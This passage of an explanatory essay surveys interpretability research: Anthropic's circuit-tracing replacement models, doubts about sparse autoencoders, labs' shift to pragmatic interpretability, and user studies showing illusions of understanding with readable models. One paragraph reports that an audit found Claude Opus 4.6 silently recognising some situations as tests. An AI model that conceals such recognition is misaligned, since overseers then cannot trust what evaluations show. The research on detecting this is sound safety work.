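*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a later paper co-written by Lampinen, explains why discarding small variations is risky. The researchers trained small networks to compute an easy property and a hard property of the same input, then kept only the main directions of variation in the networks' internal numbers. One network still identified the easy property perfectly with two directions, but its accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until the researchers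 kept at least four. A picture of the two largest directions would have suggested that the network had not learned the hard property.

The amount a number varies is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it, just as the size of a linear weight is a poor guide to what a feature tells us about the world. Trusting such a copy on new inputs is the same mistake as trusting the bank's surrogate on its new student borrowers. The mistake is easier to make with internal simplifications, because the copy consists largely of the original's parts and looks more authoritative than a separate tree.

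### Anthropic's replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a much larger kind of copy at the AI company Anthropic. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons that process the information at each word. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what it represents. The researchers replaced these blocks with a "cross-layer transcoder", millions of new units trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs. A penalty keeps nearly all the units inactive at any moment. In the largest version for a small 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the ten million units were active per word.

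Many of the new units are easier to describe than neurons. For example, one responds to the word "digital", and another promotes words that name a sport. The researchers label each unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

With the new units replacing all the neurons, the 18-layer model's copy matched the original's top prediction for the next word in 50 per cent of tests. The tests excluded words that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. It is still low for a model meant to be studied in place of the original. Small errors in one layer feed into the next and accumulate.

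To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a corrected copy. They run the original on the same text, record its attention patterns, and fix the copy's to match. They also measure the transcoder's error at each point and add it back as a separate term. The corrected copy then matches the original exactly, but only because they built it to. Similarly, if a surrogate gives an applicant 45 points and the original gives her 50, adding an "error term" of 5 produces a perfect match without explaining where the 5 points came from.

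The useful measure is how much of the explanation passes through error terms. For one example text, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the input words through readable units, and the rest began in an error term. The complete diagram for even a short text can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most important parts. This makes the diagram easier to take in but reduces the share explained further. In one of their examples, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 units and other nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

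### Checking the copy against the original

A diagram of the copy is only a hypothesis about the original, which the researchers test by interfering with the original. Their clearest case is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The diagram shows three main routes that together give 95. Two estimate the size of the sum, one roughly and one more precisely, and the third works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9.

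If this is right, disturbing the 6 should change the last digit but not the size. The researchers reversed the units for "ends in 6", and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. They then reversed the units for "ends in 9". The answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment supports the idea that the model computes the size and the last digit separately, but the details are less certain.

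The strength of the connection between two units in a diagram had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much switching off the first unit changed the activity of the second. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The effects became less similar over further layers, and their sizes sometimes differed wildly. The copy is thus a fair guide to a unit's effects on nearby layers, but becomes a poor one over many layers.

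The tests on individual diagrams were fairly easy to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of units at once, checked mainly whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. A diagram could pass such a test even if many of its connections were wrong.

The method can't explain some outputs. Because the copy reuses the original's attention, a diagram can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers B. The diagram attributes this to units that respond to the text of option B, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was an error term,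 so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The labels can be wrong too. Even in arithmetic, where researchers can test a unit on every possible sum, Ameisen and colleagues found they had mislabelled units when they relied on examples of ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a unit for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be much worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

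Madsen and colleagues cite more basic doubts about sparse autoencoders, close relatives of the transcoder that describe a network's internal numbers with a small set of active units. Retraining one from a different random starting point gives a different set of units. On some standard tests, versions with random components did as well as fully trained ones, a kind of comparison that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. These results suggest that the tests can't distinguish a discovery about the network from an artefact of the method. Experiments on the original network, like the one with 36 + 59, are harder to pass by accident.

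### A retreat from complete explanations

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team previously aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes.

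Google DeepMind's team had made a similar decision a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that the team can solve directly and measure.

One of the methods that Anthropic now favours translates a model's internal numbers into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the numbers in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards closer reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods.

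They had reason to confirm them, because the training rewards any wording that lets the second copy recover the numbers, and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or even readable. In principle, a sentence could carry information that its ordinary meaning doesn't include, much as the estimate for bone spurs carried information about cartilage. Anthropic uses tools like this in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

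In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too soon. The best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated things came from InceptionV1, an old image network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata blames design flaws in the network and weak tools for studying it. He finds that with a better design, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

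He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, people may not need replacement models, with their error terms, to say what the parts of a network represent. They would still have to explain how billions of readable neurons work together. A linear model with 10,000 well-named features poses the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

Experience with tiny networks suggests how hard that second step is. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and did not succeed, although its predictions could be worked out by hand with a calculator and enough time.

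## What people do when a model looks understandable

The researchers who could not explain a network with 432 parameters knew that they had failed. But someone who reads a short formula or a tidy graph may never discover that she does not understand the model. She has an illusion of interpretability if she believes she understands it but would fail a test of that understanding.

The right test of a person's understanding depends on what she thinks she can do with the model. She could be asked to predict its output for a new case, pick out cases it gets wrong, or say where it is unreliable. A readable format creates an illusion of understanding if it raises her confidence without improving her performance at the task she needs to do. Suppose two loan officers both rate their understanding at 6 out of 7, but one can predict nine of the model's next ten decisions and the other only three. We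 couldn't tell from the ratings alone which officer is mistaken.

A person can be able to predict a model's output but unable to catch its errors, because prediction requires only the formula, while catching errors also requires knowledge of borrowers or patients. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore measures these abilities separately in an experiment on forecasting bicycle rentals. It scores people's final forecasts, their answers to questions about the model, and their ability to recognise where the model performs poorly.

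Partial understanding is not an illusion if the reader knows it is partial. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) makes this point about scientists, whose explanations are always incomplete. It recommends using formal models and preregistration (committing to predictions and analyses in advance) to find out where an explanation fails.

### How well people think they understand a zipper

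Psychologists have studied a more general form of the problem since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

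One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A borrower who knows that paying on time raises her credit score might mistakenly think she also knows how the lender calculates it.

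A fall in people's ratings of their own understanding doesn't prove that they have discovered a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Self-ratings also tend to drop when researchers ask for them a second time, whatever happens in between. Two of the three experiments therefore included a comparison group that explained nothing. To show that a model's readers have an illusion of understanding, researchers have to test what the readers know as well as ask them how much they know.

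### Loan predictions in coloured cells

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) did both in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They asked 147 people, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, to imagine lending money through a website. A random forest of 100 trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with cells colored red if, according to SHAP, their values raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 worked alone online.

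Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

| Stage just completed | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not included |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
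| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

In six of the test questions, participants chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest predicted risk from a set of three. Someone who guessed every time would expect to get

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.87

questions right. The online participants averaged 2.66 and the moderated ones 2.85, so they beat guessing by about one question in eight. When they had to choose a range, they typically missed by about one, so they had learned something about the model.

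In the online study, people barely changed their ratings until they saw their results, so a habit of giving lower ratings the second time can't easily explain the fall. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the moderated study, where people spent more time on it. The online participants, who worked alone, seem to have needed proof of their mistakes before they lowered their ratings.

Participants made some of the mistakes by generalizing from a few cases. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected those predictions.

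Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study can't show whether the coloured cells improved people's predictions, only that people overrated what they had learned. The study also used a black box with explanations added afterwards. Testing whether a readable model has the same effect requires showing people a model whose complete formula fits on the screen.

### Pricing flats with the formula in view

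*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model used two features for some participants, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and eight for others, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only which features it used.

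Everyone could see all eight facts about each flat. The researchers also built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for the ordinary flats, so only the presentation could cause a difference in behaviour. The predictions that the paper lists for the two-feature model fit the formula

price = 350,000 · bathrooms + 1,000 · square feet − 260,000

so a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000.

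The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others practised on ten flats, for which they saw the model's prediction and, after estimating the price themselves, the actual price. For each of twelve new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The researchers calculated two distances:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess at it|

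deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate|

As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Their average error was $129,000 lower than that of the worst group, who saw all eight weights. That group did worse even than people who saw no weights. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, by contrast, longer sets of rules had mainly slowed people down.

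Understanding the two-feature model didn't make people follow it more closely. Doing so would have helped them on ordinary flats, because their own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's. The final estimates in the four groups with a model were almost equally accurate. The largest difference between groups was about $16,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the average price.

The last two flats were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Anyone who could see the weights had the information to notice this.

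Yet people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who didn't. Those with the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no true price, but they were confident that the model overpriced it.

The other unusual flat was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People who saw any version of the model made larger errors than people who saw none, and those who saw its weights made larger errors than those who didn't. But the evidence for this flat is less clear, because the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

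A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones. The main results were the same. For the flat with three bathrooms, the model predicted $150,000, and people who saw the two-feature formula estimated $146,000.

These results don't quite show an illusion of interpretability, because people with the two-feature formula did understand the model well enough to predict its output, but failed to notice when it was wrong about a flat. They also showed little sign of false confidence. In the first experiment, their confidence in the model was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than that of people with the eight-feature black box, and in the second there was no significant difference.

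### When the effect disappeared

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they saw a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its prediction scores 1. Groups shown a model averaged between 0.55 and 0.64, with no significant difference between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. Another group was told the same predictions came from a human expert and followed them no more closely. This time, seeing the weights did not make people significantly worse at correcting the model's prediction for either unusual flat.

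Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons for the change. People may have looked at each flat more carefully because they had to price it themselves first. They also had a different number in front of them when they gave their final estimate. In the earlier experiments, that number was their guess at the model's prediction. People with the two-feature formula had worked out a price close to $1.5 million, while people without the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

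The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those with no warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, both for the original flat and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Guessing the prediction therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the flat itself. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

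Visible weights therefore did harm under some conditions, and a small change to the screen, adding a warning, could remove that harm. But the researchers could write a warning that pointed to the features at fault because they already knew the model's weakness. They suggest that a second model could flag unusual cases automatically. That model would probably miss a fault that affects ordinary cases, such as the low risk that the pneumonia model predicted for patients with asthma.

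The participants were also lay people doing a short task for a fixed payment, so errors didn't reduce their pay. An estate agent might examine a flat with three bathrooms more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expect that results could differ for other users, models or tasks.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 people with machine learning experience at a large technology company and later surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants examined a model that predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some were given a generalized additive model, whose curves show exactly how it makes predictions, and others were given boosted trees with SHAP explanations. The two models were almost equally accurate.

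The researchers had interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work, and planted four of these problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the dataset. The charts then showed a sharp spike in the model's predictions at age 38.

| Planted fault | People who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
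| Federal employees entered under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The 11 participants found a quarter of the faults they could have found, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One person using the additive model saw the spike at 38, didn't know why it was there, and decided it "makes sense". This is much closer to an illusion of interpretability than anything in the experiments with flats.

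They were more careful about two broader questions. Ten of the 11 raised concerns about using a model today that was trained on 1994 data, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may grow when people believe that a source knows more than it does, or mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

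In the survey, the researchers showed about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment. Few participants understood what the charts showed, and for each of the three kinds of chart, fewer than 6 per cent could accurately describe the score axis.

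Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than users of SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts made no sense. They were also more confident that they understood the charts. Across the whole survey, confidence in reading the charts correlated with accuracy at 0.49, so it was a rough guide to ability. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

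Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists "over-trust and misuse" these tools. Many professionals in their study missed faults while feeling confident, but no group worked without a tool, so the study can't show that the charts made them less careful. Four people noticed the spike at 38, and perhaps nobody would have noticed it without a chart.

### Readers who do find faults

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their model's weakness by reading it for ways to make it fail. They saw the weight of $350,000 per bathroom, realised that the model would overprice a small flat with several bathrooms, and built their test cases from this. The participants had the same formula but were pricing one flat after another, and they mostly missed the problem.

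The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were also examining a model rather than using it to treat a patient. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, a participant with only two months of machine learning experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, pointing out that those people would grow older and that the model didn't account for that.

People can also become more confident because they understand more. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts in data analysis, on CALM, a new kind of additive model in which a feature's effect can depend on stated conditions. They answered 83.2 per cent of five warm-up questions about an artificial model correctly with CALM. In the main comparison, they also performed better with CALM, found it easier to use and felt more confident. An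 advantage remained among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert.

That is the opposite of an illusion, at least for the skill the study tested. But the study was small and came from the paper that introduced the model. Participants received instructions on how to read the charts and then answered questions about them. A doctor who passed such a test could still fail to notice when the model was wrong about a patient.

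### When an illusion is dangerous

A false sense of understanding is dangerous when someone acts on it, the mistake has serious consequences, and nothing else would catch it in time. A borrower who misreads her credit score may lose a lot if she closes an old account, thinking this will raise her score, and then applies for a mortgage. If she is only curious about the score, misreading it does her no harm.

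An invented example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a lender uses a model to value 10,000 flats a year, and the model badly overprices 100 of them. Staff catch 40 of these if the model is a black box, but only 30 if they can see the weights, which distract them. A specialist might also read the weights before the lender starts using the model, and correct a fault that causes half the bad valuations.

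| | Black box | Readable, no review | Readable, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad valuations | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Caught by staff | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Missed by staff | 60 | 70 | 35 |
| Still missed if a surveyor catches 90% of the rest | 6 | 7 | 3.5 |

The visible weights lead to ten more bad valuations if the lender has no surveyor, but only one more if it has one. In this example, the surveyor's review matters more than the distraction. The readable model does better than the black box if the review removes more than one in seven of the bad valuations.

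A readable model leads to the worst results when people skip the review. A manager who sees a two-line formula may think there is nothing to check, and may even dismiss the surveyor. This is the strongest reason to worry about an illusion of interpretability, but neither the experiments with flats nor the study of data scientists measured whether organisations skip reviews for this reason.

An obviously opaque model can give people a reason to ask for tests. A hospital that can't read a network has to judge it by its results, so it has an obvious reason to try it on its own patients first. The hospital could test a six-item score the same way, but its doctors might not see the need.

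Hiding the weights doesn't reliably make individual users cautious, though. People shown the model without its weights also gave higher prices for the unusual flats than people with no model. They apparently thought the model accounted for the layout, which it did not. In the loan study, online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only the predictions, and the explanations raised this by less than half a point.

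Testing a model on past cases also has limits. More of the same hospital records would only have confirmed the asthma rule, so good test results could have made users of an opaque model just as confident in the same mistake.

A hospital can easily test whether its doctors overestimate how well they understand a score. It could ask them to predict the score's output for ten patients, including a few for whom the score is known to be wrong, and to say which outputs they would overrule. Chromik and colleagues found that showing people their results lowered their confidence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the weights until someone requests them. A doctor treating a patient would then see less on the screen, while a colleague checking the model for faults could still open the whole formula.
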